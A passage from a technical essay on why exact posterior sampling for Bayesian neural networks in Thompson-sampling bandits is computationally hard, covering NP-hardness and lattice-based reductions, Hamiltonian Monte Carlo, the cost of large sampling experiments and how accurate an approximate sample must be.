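The next argument applies to every algorithm, including those that exploit the formula. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, remark that posterior sampling for neural networks is "in general, NP-hard".

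Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that it is NP-hard to decide whether a certain network of three threshold units, which output only yes or no, can reproduce a list of examples. Others later proved similar results for ReLU networks. Blum and Rivest used a puzzle called set splitting, which also works here. A host must seat $n$ guests at two tables so that none of $m$ listed trios sits together. Checking a seating is easy, but finding one is NP-hard.

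To turn the puzzle into a bandit history, take a network with $n$ inputs, two ReLU units and no biases:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x).$$

For each guest $i$, the history contains two actions that are 0 everywhere except in place $i$, where one has 1 and the other has $-1$. For each trio, it contains the action with 1 in the three guests' places and 0 elsewhere. Each of these actions received a reward of 1.

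A network that fits the guests' rewards exactly must satisfy

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)=1,\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-u_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-v_i)=1.$$

The equation on the left requires $u_i$ or $v_i$ to be positive, and the equation on the right requires one of them to be negative, so one is 1 and the other is $-1$. We can read $u_i=1$ as a seat at the left table and $u_i=-1$ as a seat at the right. Since $v=-u$, the network computes $|u\cdot x|$, and its prediction for a trio is $|u_i+u_j+u_k|$, which is 1 if the trio is split between the tables and 3 if it isn't. The network can therefore fit all the rewards if and only if a valid seating exists.

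Real rewards are noisy, so we must show that a posterior draw is close to an exact fit. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let all $2n$ weights have independent standard normal priors. Suppose a valid seating exists.

If the signs of a network's $u_i$ give an invalid seating, then at least one of its predictions is off by 1/2 or more. (If every error were below 1/2, each $u_i$ and $v_i$ would have opposite signs and sizes above 1/2, and a trio at one table would have a prediction above 3/2.) Its total squared error is therefore at least 1/4. On the other hand, a network whose weights all lie within $\delta$ of an exact fit has a total squared error of at most $(2n+9m)\delta^2$. Choose $\delta$ to make this 1/8. The likelihood of every such network exceeds that of every invalid one by a factor of at least $e^{1/(16\sigma^2)}$. If $p$ is the prior probability of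 the networks near the exact fit, then

$$P(\text{invalid seating}\mid H)\le\frac{e^{-1/(16\sigma^2)}}{p},\qquad p\ge(0.44\,\delta)^{2n}.$$

The probability $p$ is tiny, but $\ln(1/p)$ grows only about as fast as $n\ln n$, so the noise doesn't have to be exponentially small. With 100 guests and 200 trios, a noise standard deviation of 0.007 puts more than 99% of the posterior on valid seatings. More noise would also work if the history repeated each action often enough.

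This gives a randomized way to solve the puzzle by writing down the history, drawing a network from the posterior, reading off the seating and checking it. The check always fails if no valid seating exists and succeeds at least 99% of the time if one does. RP is the class of problems with a quick randomized method that never gives a false yes and finds a true yes at least half the time. So if exact draws were quick, an NP-hard problem would be in RP and RP would equal NP, which most researchers believe is false.

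### Approximate draws and single actions

The argument also applies to approximate sampling. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, and it is at most 1. A sampler at distance 0.5 from the posterior would still find a valid seating in at least 49% of its draws. A sampler at distance 0.9 would find one in at least 9% of its draws, so the chance that 150 independent draws all fail would be less than one in a million.

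Whang, Lindgren and Dimakis (2021), in *Composing Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems*, prove a similar theorem for normalizing flows, networks that turn random noise into data such as images by reversible steps. Flows are designed to make sampling and computing densities easy. Yet an efficient algorithm for fixing some of the outputs, such as half the pixels, and sampling the rest, even approximately, would imply RP = NP. A posterior can therefore be hard to sample even when the prior is easy to sample and its density is easy to compute.

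How hard posterior sampling is depends on the accuracy required. In *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo*, Parulekar, Rout and colleagues (2025) study priors given by image-generating diffusion models, for which accurate posterior sampling is also hard in the worst case. They prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can sample from a distribution that is close both to the posterior of a slightly blurred prior and, in Fisher divergence, to the true posterior. Fisher divergence compares the slopes of the log densities, so a small value means that the samples are distributed correctly near each peak, but it only weakly constrains how often each peak comes up. In the network $|w\cdot x|$ above, a sampler that never left one peak would have a small Fisher divergence, but a Thompson sampling agent explores by moving between the peaks.

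Returning only Thompson sampling's action, without the sampled network's weights, is still hard, because a program that did this could be used to find a valid seating. The program is given the seating history and two actions, one with 1 in the places of guests 1 and 2 and one with 1 in guest 1's place only. The joint action has reward 2 if the sampled network seats the two guests together and 0 otherwise, while the single action always has reward 1, so the program's choice shows where the sampled network puts guest 2. We then add the joint action to the history with the matching reward, 2 or 0, and ask about guest 3. After $n-1$ such questions everyone has a seat, and with slightly less noise to allow for the extra rewards, the seating is almost always valid if a valid one exists.

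### Is RP ≠ NP still open?

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve quickly without randomness. It lies inside RP, which lies inside NP, so a proof that RP ≠ NP would also settle whether P equals NP. As of late November 2026, nobody had published a proof either way.

AI has been getting closer to answering related questions. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Researchers have long considered it a "warmup" for the main problem, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt in which 117 AI agents had produced 457 machine-checked lemmas in about twenty hours, without getting visibly closer to an answer. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu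 and Sabin, 2026) reports unconfirmed rumours of results too dangerous to publish.

This argument would fail if P equaled NP. A 1986 result of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani implies that nearly exact sampling would then take only polynomial time in principle, at least for weights rounded to finitely many digits.

### Worst cases and typical ones

The seating history is artificial. The networks near any one exact fit for 100 guests have a prior probability of around $e^{-1100}$, so if the true network were drawn from the prior, an agent would almost never encounter such a history. Bayesian regret averages over the prior, so it would hardly change if the sampler failed on one.

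The theorem also concerns what happens as puzzles grow, and it gives no running time for a network of fixed size. It relies on a network with only two hidden units. With as many hidden units as there are different actions in the history, a network can fit any rewards, so deciding whether a fit exists becomes trivial. Training a large network usually finds a good fit, but sampling is harder because finding one good network isn't enough. A sampler must return each plausible network with the right probability.

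Worst-case hardness can be only loosely related to difficulty in practice, and Bayesian networks are an example. A Bayesian network (which is not a neural network) is a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. Exact and approximate inference in these models are both NP-hard, as *Measuring the Hardness of Stochastic Sampling on Bayesian Networks with Deterministic Causalities* (Yu and van Engelen, 2012) recounts. The paper reports how often a sampler had to reject an impossible combination of values in six real networks, several of them medical. The rejection rate was 0% for three networks and 27%, 97% and 98% for the others. Size predicted the rate poorly, since a network with 422 variables had no rejections and the one at 98% had only 109 variables.

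### From sampling to learning

To say something about typical histories, one needs a problem that is hard on average. The link comes from a property of exact draws. Let $\theta$ be the true weights, drawn from the prior, let $\theta'$ be a posterior draw, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the posterior mean, the average prediction over the posterior. Given the history, $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are independent and have the same distribution, so

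$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\theta'}(x)-f_\theta(x))^2\mid H\big]=2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(f_\theta(x)\mid H\big)=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f(x)-f_\theta(x))^2\mid H\big].$$

The posterior mean has the lowest average squared error of any predictor, and a single posterior draw has exactly twice that error. So whenever the data are enough for some method to predict well, even a slow one, a fast exact sampler would also predict well. But there are families of networks that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can learn.

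In *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) study a network whose inputs are vectors of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, as in the neural bandit. The network takes the dot product of the input with a secret unit vector $w$, multiplies the result by a factor $\gamma \ge 2\sqrt d$, and passes it through a wave with period 1. A single hidden layer of ReLU units can produce such a wave exactly over any bounded range. The learner sees the outputs with a little Gaussian noise.

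The secret direction is hard to find because a guess predicts almost nothing until it is nearly right. For a cosine wave with 100 inputs and $\gamma=20$, a guess only 6 degrees off gives predictions whose correlation with the truth is below $10^{-37}$, and a random direction in 100 dimensions is usually nearly 90 degrees off. An algorithm that improves its guess step by step therefore gets no useful signal about which way to move.

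Li and colleagues prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm could learn these networks even slightly better than a constant guess, a quantum computer could solve a lattice problem called GapSVP in polynomial time. A lattice is the set of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of $d$ given vectors. GapSVP is the problem of telling whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is below some length or longer than it by a large factor, which here is polynomial in $d$. The result requires a hidden layer somewhat wider than $\sqrt{d\ln d}$ and noise that shrinks no faster than a power of $d$.

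Consider a uniform prior on the secret direction. The number of distinguishable directions is exponential in $d$, so a polynomial number of rewards contains enough information to identify the right one, although searching through them all would take exponential time. After that many rewards, the posterior mean predicts well, and so would a posterior draw. An efficient sampler for this prior would therefore contradict the lattice assumption. Unlike in the seating puzzle, the history here is typical of the prior.

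The lattice assumption is stronger than RP ≠ NP. Researchers have proved GapSVP to be NP-hard only for factors that grow more slowly than any power of $d$, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the assumption. In November 2026 Anthropic found a new quantum attack on some structured lattices, which underlie current encryption standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptography reviewers, says that Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices and that other findings strengthened the theory behind them. Li and colleagues rely on the hardness of lattices in general, so the attack does not affect their result.

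Learning can be hard even without noise once a network has two hidden layers. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) starts from functions of bits that are hard to learn and builds a network that treats the sign of each Gaussian input as a bit. A continuous network can't switch abruptly between the two signs near zero, so an extra part of the network detects inputs there and forces the output to zero. An efficient learner for these networks would solve learning with rounding, a cryptographic problem assumed to be hard. The paper also proves, without any unproved assumption, that every method using only averages over the data needs either superpolynomially many averages or extreme precision. These methods include noisy gradient descent and nearly all known methods with guarantees.

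A bandit agent chooses its actions, which can help it learn a network with one hidden layer, at least without noise. An efficient algorithm can learn any such ReLU network from its outputs at inputs the algorithm chooses. But Chen and colleagues show that, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, no efficient algorithm can learn networks of some larger fixed depth, even if it can choose the inputs.

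Unlike the neural bandit's prior, all these priors are designed to hide a secret. The closest results that Chen and colleagues mention concern random weights, but they apply only to networks whose depth grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs, and only to a restricted class of algorithms. The neural bandit has two hidden layers, and its posterior might be easy to sample for a reason nobody has found.

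### Networks that can be sampled quickly

McDonald and Barron prove that some posteriors with many peaks do allow quick sampling. Their network has one hidden layer of $K$ neurons and $d$ inputs:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^K c_k\,\psi(w_k\cdot x).$$

The output weights $c_k$ are fixed at $V/K$ or $-V/K$ for some constant $V$, so the agent learns only the $Kd$ inner weights. The prior on each neuron's weights is uniform over vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1. The activation $\psi$ must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows squared ReLU and tanh. The posterior gives the $N$ observations a weight of $\beta$, which in ordinary Bayes is one divided by the noise variance.

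The log posterior isn't log-concave, meaning that it doesn't curve downwards everywhere. In any direction $q$ (with a block $q_k$ for each neuron) its curvature is

$$-\beta\sum_i\Big(\sum_k c_k\,\psi'(w_k\cdot x_i)\,q_k\cdot x_i\Big)^2+\beta\sum_i e_i\sum_k c_k\,\psi''(w_k\cdot x_i)\,(q_k\cdot x_i)^2,$$

where $e_i$ is the network's error on observation $i$. The left term is never positive and would be the only one in a linear model. The right term comes from the bend in $\psi$ and can be positive.

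To cancel it, McDonald and Barron invent an extra random number for each observation and neuron, $\xi_{ik}$, equal to $w_k\cdot x_i$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/\rho$. Once these numbers are fixed, the curvature gains a term $-\rho\sum_{i,k}(q_k\cdot x_i)^2$, and a large enough $\rho$ outweighs the positive part. The sampler draws the $\xi$s, then draws the weights given the $\xi$s. Both steps involve only log-concave distributions if

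$$Kd\ge C(\beta N)^2,$$

for a constant $C$ that depends on $V$, the activation and the size of the rewards. MCMC handles such distributions in polynomial time, as it does the logistic posterior, and its draws are again slightly off.

With $V=1$, $C$ is at least 158, so the condition requires at least 158 million weights for 1,000 rewards with noise variance 1. In that case, a second condition in the theorem limits the network to about 44 neurons, so each action must be a list of at least 3.6 million numbers. Giving the data less weight (a smaller $\beta$) relaxes the main condition but slows learning. For a related prior, McDonald and Barron separately guarantee that predictions become accurate with more data, but they could not satisfy the conditions for accuracy and quick sampling at the same time.

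Another special case is a network with a hidden layer much wider than the number of observations. Its posterior over functions approaches a Gaussian process, a Gaussian distribution over functions, for which the exact formulas of linear models apply. Chen and colleagues also cite an algorithm that learns ReLU networks of any depth without biases in time polynomial in the number of inputs when the network's size is fixed. Such algorithms return one good network, not posterior draws.

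### Finding the best action

Even if drawing a network from the posterior took no computation, the agent would still have to find the action with the highest reward under that network. This is easy in the neural bandit, where running all 1,000 actions through the network takes 7.7 million multiplications, or about 8 microseconds at a trillion multiplications per second.

It becomes hard when actions cover a continuous range. Suppose an action is any list of $n$ numbers between $-1$ and $1$, such as the settings of a machine. If the reward is linear, the agent sets each number to 1 or $-1$ according to the sign of its weight. With a single hidden layer of ReLU units, the seating puzzle comes back. Let the network compute

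$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n|x_i|-\sum_{\text{trios}}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|x_i+x_j+x_k|-1\big).$$

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, and so does each term in the sum over trios. The left sum reaches its maximum of $n$ only when every $x_i$ is 1 or $-1$, which is a seating. The penalty is then zero exactly when every trio is split, so the maximum of $g$ is $n$ if a valid seating exists. If none exists, the maximum is at most $n-2$, because some trio has three numbers of the same sign, and that trio lowers $g$ by at least 2 whatever the sizes of its numbers. An algorithm that could find the maximum to within less than 1 would therefore solve the puzzle.

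Finding the action that maximizes a network's output is also hard for agents that don't sample from a posterior, such as a greedy agent that trains one network or an agent that uses upper confidence bounds. If an action consists of 100 numbers, a grid with ten values for each number already contains $10^{100}$ actions. In practice, an agent can use hill climbing from many random starting points and take the best action it finds, but it can't be sure that this is the best action under the network it drew. Thompson sampling is then only approximate, even with an exact posterior sample.

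## What accurate sampling of a network's posterior costs

The hardness proofs don't show how much computation an accurate posterior sample takes for a given ordinary network and dataset, so that has to be measured. The most thorough measurement so far used 512 specialised chips and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a faster form of MCMC.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published the basic method in 1953 to simulate molecules. Applied to a network, it keeps one current set of weights $\theta$ and repeats three steps:

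1. Change the weights slightly at random to get a proposal $\theta^*$.
2. Divide prior times likelihood at $\theta^*$ by prior times likelihood at $\theta$.
3. Move to $\theta^*$ with probability equal to this ratio, or with certainty if it is above 1. Otherwise stay, and count $\theta$ as a sample again.

To see why this preserves the posterior, suppose many such chains are already distributed according to it. If setting A is three times as probable as setting B, three times as many chains are at A. Chains at A that propose B move there one time in three, while chains at B that propose A always move. The same number therefore move in each direction, so the distribution of chains stays the same.

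The method is slow because random changes mostly cancel out. A chain needs about 10,000 steps to get 100 step lengths from its starting point. The steps must also be small, since almost any large random change to a trained network ruins its fit.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Four physicists, Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth, found a way round this in 1987, and Radford Neal brought it to neural networks in the 1990s. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares it to a puck sliding without friction over a hilly surface. The puck's position is the list of weights, and the height of the surface is

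$$U(\theta)=-\ln\big[P(\theta)\,P(H\mid\theta)\big],$$

so plausible networks lie in the valleys. The puck keeps going in one direction for a long time, whereas a random walk keeps doubling back. One iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw a momentum $p$, with one number per weight, from the standard bell curve.
2. Simulate the slide in $L$ small steps of size $\varepsilon$, called leapfrog steps. Each one updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half step:

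$$p\leftarrow p-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\varepsilon p,\qquad p\leftarrow p-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(\theta).$$

3. Compute the energy $E=U(\theta)+\tfrac12\|p\|^2$ at the start and the end of the slide. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1,e^{E_{\text{start}}-E_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise keep the old ones. Discard the momentum.

The gradient $\nabla U$ is the slope of the surface in the direction of each weight. Computing it takes one pass over all the data, and each leapfrog step needs one new gradient.

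For a single weight with a standard normal posterior, the slope of the negative log density at $\theta$ is $\theta$. With step size $\varepsilon=0.3$, one leapfrog step from $\theta=1$ and momentum $p=0.5$ changes the momentum to 0.35, then the weight to 1.105, then the momentum to 0.184. The energy rises from 0.6250 to 0.6275, so the chain accepts the move with probability 99.75%.

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, and the chain would accept every move. The accept-or-reject step corrects exactly for the errors of the leapfrog steps. This works because leapfrog steps can be run backwards and preserve volume, so the argument about the crowd of chains also applies to pairs of weights and momentum. Without fresh momentum, the puck could never climb higher than its starting energy allows.

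The best trajectory length for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo depends on the shape of the posterior. If the posterior is Gaussian with the same standard deviation $\alpha$ in every direction, the simulated particle oscillates with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, its position depends only on its random starting momentum, so one iteration gives an exact, independent draw. After a full period, it is back where it started, so a chain with that trajectory length never moves. A network's posterior does not have this regular shape, and no trajectory length makes a single iteration exact.

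### Why a finite run is never quite exact

If a Markov chain starts from a posterior draw, every later state is also a posterior draw. But no such draw is available at the start, so the chain has to begin somewhere else. Under mild conditions, the influence of the starting point fades as the chain runs, and the distribution of its state approaches the posterior in the limit. Practitioners therefore discard the early iterations, known as the burn-in. Some error remains after any finite number of iterations, and for a neural network nobody can compute how large it is.

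Separate peaks in the posterior are the main danger. According to *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026), Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a local sampler, which explores one peak efficiently but struggles to jump to another. In the earlier example of a network that computes $|w\cdot x|$, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ fit the data equally well but disagree about an untried action. To move between them, the second weight must pass through zero, where the network predicts 0 for an action that paid 1. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1, the negative log posterior is about 50 units higher there. The chance that a trajectory starts with enough kinetic energy in that direction is below one in $10^{20}$.

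### More than 60 million epochs

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sought the best samples they could get, whether or not the method was practical. Their main network was a ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, trained on 40,960 small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. They replaced its ReLU units with a smooth alternative because a smoother posterior surface raises the sampler's acceptance rate. The computation ran on 512 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

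The prior gave each weight a standard deviation of 0.447. They argued that the prior largely sets the width of the posterior, so they used the quarter-period rule with $\alpha=0.447$, which gives a slide of length 0.702. With a step size of 0.00001, each slide took 70,248 leapfrog steps, and each step required a full pass over the photographs. Larger steps would have required fewer passes, but the average acceptance probability fell from 72% at this size to 12.5% at a size 50 times larger. A slide needs so many steps because the step size has to suit the narrowest direction of the posterior and the slide has to be long enough for the widest.

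The experiment used three chains, each with 50 iterations of burn-in and 240 more that were kept. The 870 iterations took 61 million passes over the data (epochs). Ordinary training of the same network took 500 epochs, so each iteration used as many epochs as training 140 networks. An iteration took about an hour, so each chain ran for roughly 12 days. A second network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, needed 24,836 leapfrog steps per sample.

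With its predictions averaged over the samples, the network classified 89.6% of the test photographs correctly, against 83.4% for one ordinarily trained network and 88.5% for an ensemble that combined the predictions of 50 separately trained networks. But Izmailov and colleagues call their method impractical for most realistic uses and offer it as a reference for judging methods that need less computation. In a recent survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still treat the method as the gold standard.

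### Whether the chains converged

The usual check, $\hat R$, compares the variance of the samples pooled from all chains with the average variance within a single chain. If every chain has explored the same distribution, $\hat R$ is close to 1. If the chains are stuck in different places, the pooled variance is larger and $\hat R$ rises.

The chains mostly agreed in their predictions, with an $\hat R$ below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on the photographs and 98% on the film reviews. Most individual weights also had a low $\hat R$, but for some it was very large, so the chains were sampling from different distributions in weight space.

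For a Thompson sampling agent, a large $\hat R$ for the weights need not matter, because chains can settle on copies of one network that differ only in the order of the hidden units and make the same predictions. But a good $\hat R$ for the predictions does not show that the chains have covered the posterior. In the $|w\cdot x|$ network, two chains that both start near $(1,1)$ would agree, and both would miss half the posterior.

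In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) tested the published samples on less familiar inputs. All three chains chose the same label for 90% of the ordinary test photographs, but for fewer than 60% under some kinds of image corruption, such as added noise. Having few samples doesn't explain the disagreement, because artificial chains made by resampling the first one agreed on more than 94% of images in every case. Each real chain had therefore explored only part of the posterior. The chains disagreed on unfamiliar inputs, and an agent has most to learn from actions unlike those it has tried.

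### A new posterior every round

Izmailov and colleagues sampled from a single posterior, but a bandit agent's posterior changes after every reward. At 70,248 leapfrog steps per draw, 50,000 rounds would take 3.5 billion passes over the data, even with a single iteration per round and no burn-in. For the photograph network, this would take nearly six years on the 512 chips, or almost three centuries with a burn-in of 50 iterations in every round.

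Sampling takes much less computation for the neural bandit itself. Its network has only 7,702 parameters, and the 2,000 counters of successes and failures reduce the data to at most 1,000 distinct actions, so one gradient takes roughly 23 million multiplications. At a trillion multiplications a second, 3.5 billion gradients take about a day, or seven weeks with the burn-in. The arithmetic is therefore feasible for this example, and the obstacle is that nobody could tell whether 50 iterations, or 5,000, were enough. In a contextual bandit, the actions don't repeat and the history averages 25,000 entries, so the same network would need more than three years with the burn-in.

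A smaller network may also need fewer leapfrog steps, though the evidence for that is mixed. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) tests two samplers on a medium-sized network. Both move along deterministic paths and change direction at random times. With a budget of ten million gradient evaluations per chain, the better sampler produced the equivalent of 70 to 170 independent draws, or at least 58,000 evaluations per draw. The other seemed to stay near the trained network it started from.

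Starting each round's chain from the previous round's sample can reduce the computation. One more reward usually changes the posterior very little, so a few iterations might be enough. Reuse saves less computation in rounds where the reward changes the posterior a lot. Suppose half of the plausible networks give an action a 99% chance of reward and the other half give it 1%. The agent samples a network from the optimistic half, takes the action, and gets no reward. The posterior probability of the optimistic half falls from 50% to 1%, but the chain starts there and has to reach the other half, perhaps by crossing a region of very low posterior probability.

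The previous sample also has the same flaw as the linear agent's reused random draw. The agent used that sample to choose its last action, so given a history that includes the action, the sample isn't a draw from the posterior, even before the new reward arrives. Running the chain long enough removes this dependence, but the point of reusing the sample was to avoid a long run.

Other shortcuts reduce the compute needed to sample a single posterior. In *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025) first fit a fast approximation and use it to speed up the full method, which makes sampling feasible for networks with up to hundreds of thousands of parameters. In *Walking on the Fiber*, Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025) train a second network to produce samples quickly, because sampling still takes a lot of compute if every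 new inference needs a fresh run. That network learns from the samples of one posterior, so a bandit agent would have to keep retraining it as new data changed the posterior.

### The case that sampling is now cheap

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling's reputation for being slow is out of date. Earlier methods took 10 or 100 times as long as training. They report that when training gives each chain a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as that training.

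Their evidence covers networks far larger than a ResNet-20. The table gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each method assigned to the correct label on test images.

| Network | Weights | Compared with | Comparison | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | Ensemble | 74% | 77% |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Ensemble | 37% | 46% |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | Averaged weights from one training run | 57% | 73% |

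Differences in accuracy were smaller, at 91% against 90% for the ResNet-18 and negligible for the transformer. The largest network wasn't compared with an ensemble, so only the results for the other two support the claim to beat ensembles. Equal computing time also matters, because the chains start from trained networks and then do further work. On a small regression task, Sommer and Rügamer gave the ensembles at least as much time as the chains. An ensemble needed 35 trained networks to match one chain, and it took longer than the chain did.

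The sampling here differs from what Izmailov and colleagues did. The first two rows come from Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*. They train several networks from different random starts and run a chain from each. They estimate the gradients from small random batches of data, and the noise in these estimates supplies the chain's randomness. They omit the accept-or-reject test because it would need the full data and would reject nearly every move in such high dimensions. Instead, they cancel any step whose energy error is unusually large for that chain, and without this safeguard the method fails badly.

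Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is exact in the limit of a long run, but that guarantee no longer holds without the acceptance test. Sommer and colleagues prove that if batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, as it normally is, the long-run distribution of their basic sampler is not the posterior, so running it longer doesn't remove the error. They rescale the gradients to even out the noise, which removes much of the error. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with known answers, the remaining squared error was between 0.04 and 0.09 (in units of the variance of the quantity they measured), against 0.0001 for a sampler that used exact gradients.

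For the largest network in the table, Sommer and Rügamer cite *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024). This method also skips the test, but it goes through the batches in one order and then in reverse so that the leading errors cancel. The paper's accuracy theorem assumes a posterior with a single peak, and in the network experiments the sampler explores the regions around individual peaks.

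Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks and that sampling "remains an approximate method". They defend skipping the test by arguing that, with small steps, the error it removes is minor compared with those from poor starting points and too few samples. That is plausible for their purpose, which is to average the predictions of many samples from one fixed posterior. Such an average can be very good even if the samples represent the peaks in the wrong proportions. Sommer and colleagues warn that a high score on test data does not show that the posterior is right.

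Thompson sampling acts on one sample, so the proportion of samples from each peak matters directly. An agent that picked one of ten such chains at random would visit each peak about as often as training happens to find it. If the posterior gives a peak a very different probability, the agent explores at the wrong rate. A score for averaged predictions doesn't show how much of this error an agent can tolerate.

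Even if sampling took no more compute than training, the total could still be large. Suppose an agent trained a network for 500 epochs in each round and then sampled for another 500. Over 50,000 rounds this comes to 50 million epochs, about 70 times less than 3.5 billion but close to the total for Izmailov and colleagues' run. Starting from the previous round's weights would reduce it further, and some bandit agents do run a short, inexact chain in every round. Sommer and Rügamer regard the compute needed to use the samples as the main remaining bottleneck, since averaging over them can multiply the compute for a prediction by up to 1,000. Thompson sampling avoids this because it needs only one sample per round.

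### Whether the exact posterior is the right target

In the neural bandit, the answer is simple because the agent's prior is the true one. For a network that models patients or photographs, nobody knows the true prior. Sharma and colleagues point out that people usually choose a Gaussian prior for every weight for convenience, not because it expresses their beliefs. An exact posterior sample would then be based on a prior that nobody believes.

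Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of prior had little effect on accuracy. On the film reviews, three families of priors scored 86.3%, 86.6% and 86.9%, and they concluded that the design of the network matters more than the prior distribution of its weights. That is reassuring for someone with thousands of labelled examples, but a bandit agent acts from the first round, when its posterior is almost entirely prior and a mistaken prior can do lasting damage.

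A second doubt comes from a result that Wenzel and colleagues published in 2020. They sampled from sharpened versions of the posterior,

$$P_\tau(\theta\mid H)\propto\big[P(H\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)\big]^{1/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. At $\tau=1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and lower temperatures concentrate it on the best-fitting networks. Wenzel and colleagues found that "cold" posteriors, with $\tau$ below 1, predicted better, and that at $\tau=1$ the average did worse than a single trained network. If so, something was wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

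Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold-posterior effect to data augmentation, which means training on cropped and mirrored copies of each image. The copies add information that the likelihood doesn't account for properly, and a lower temperature partly compensates. Without augmentation, they saw no such effect, and on the film reviews $\tau=1$ gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried. Sommer and Rügamer agree and add that the choice of likelihood also contributes.

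The best temperature for exploring may differ from the best one for predicting. If the posterior is Gaussian, a temperature of $\tau$ multiplies its standard deviations by $\sqrt\tau$. Chapelle and Li slightly improved their choice of advertisements by halving the standard deviations, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1/4. Agrawal and Goyal's theorem for linear rewards uses a wider posterior, equivalent to a temperature of roughly $d$, the number of weights.

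Izmailov and colleagues tested their samples, the closest available approximation to the posterior, on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. The samples averaged 70.9% accuracy, against 77.0% for the ensemble and 78.8% for a sampler that saves computation by using batches of data. Under heavy corruption, even a single trained network did better.

A likely cause of errors on corrupted images is that the training data carry no information about some weights. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it stay as random as they were under the prior, and they cause errors when a corrupted image makes that pixel bright. Ordinary training usually pushes such weights towards zero. The randomness hurts prediction, but it can help an agent explore. The agent is truly uncertain about an input it has never seen, and an action that uses that input might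 be the best one. Random weights lead the agent to try it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how realistically the prior represents the input's possible importance.

To reduce computation, Sharma and colleagues suggest sampling only some of the weights and fixing the rest at their trained values. In a small regression problem, sampling just the first hidden layer captured the uncertainty between data points just as well as sampling the whole network did, and training was about seven times faster. On several standard datasets, sampling more weights helped at first. Beyond some point, it made no difference on ordinary test data and made predictions worse on test data from a gap in the training data.

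## How good an approximate sample must be

In practice, an agent that uses a neural network draws its model from a distribution $Q$ that only approximates the posterior $P$. Zhang's proof split each round's regret into the drawn model's overestimate of the chosen action's reward and its underestimate of the best available reward. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) points out that the underestimate averages to zero when the draw is exact, leaving only the overestimate to control. With an approximate draw, either error can stay positive forever. The sampler may keep underrating the best action or overrating a bad one, regardless of the data.

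### Two directions of error

The usual way to measure the error of $Q$ is the alpha-divergence, a family of measures with one adjustable number $\alpha$ (unrelated to the earlier uses of that letter):

$$D_\alpha(P,Q)=\frac{1-\int p(\theta)^\alpha\,q(\theta)^{1-\alpha}\,d\theta}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two densities. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. At $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$ the formula divides by zero, but it has limits there, which are the two Kullback-Leibler divergences:

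$$\alpha\to1:\ \mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\int p\ln\frac pq,\qquad \alpha\to0:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\int q\ln\frac qp.$$

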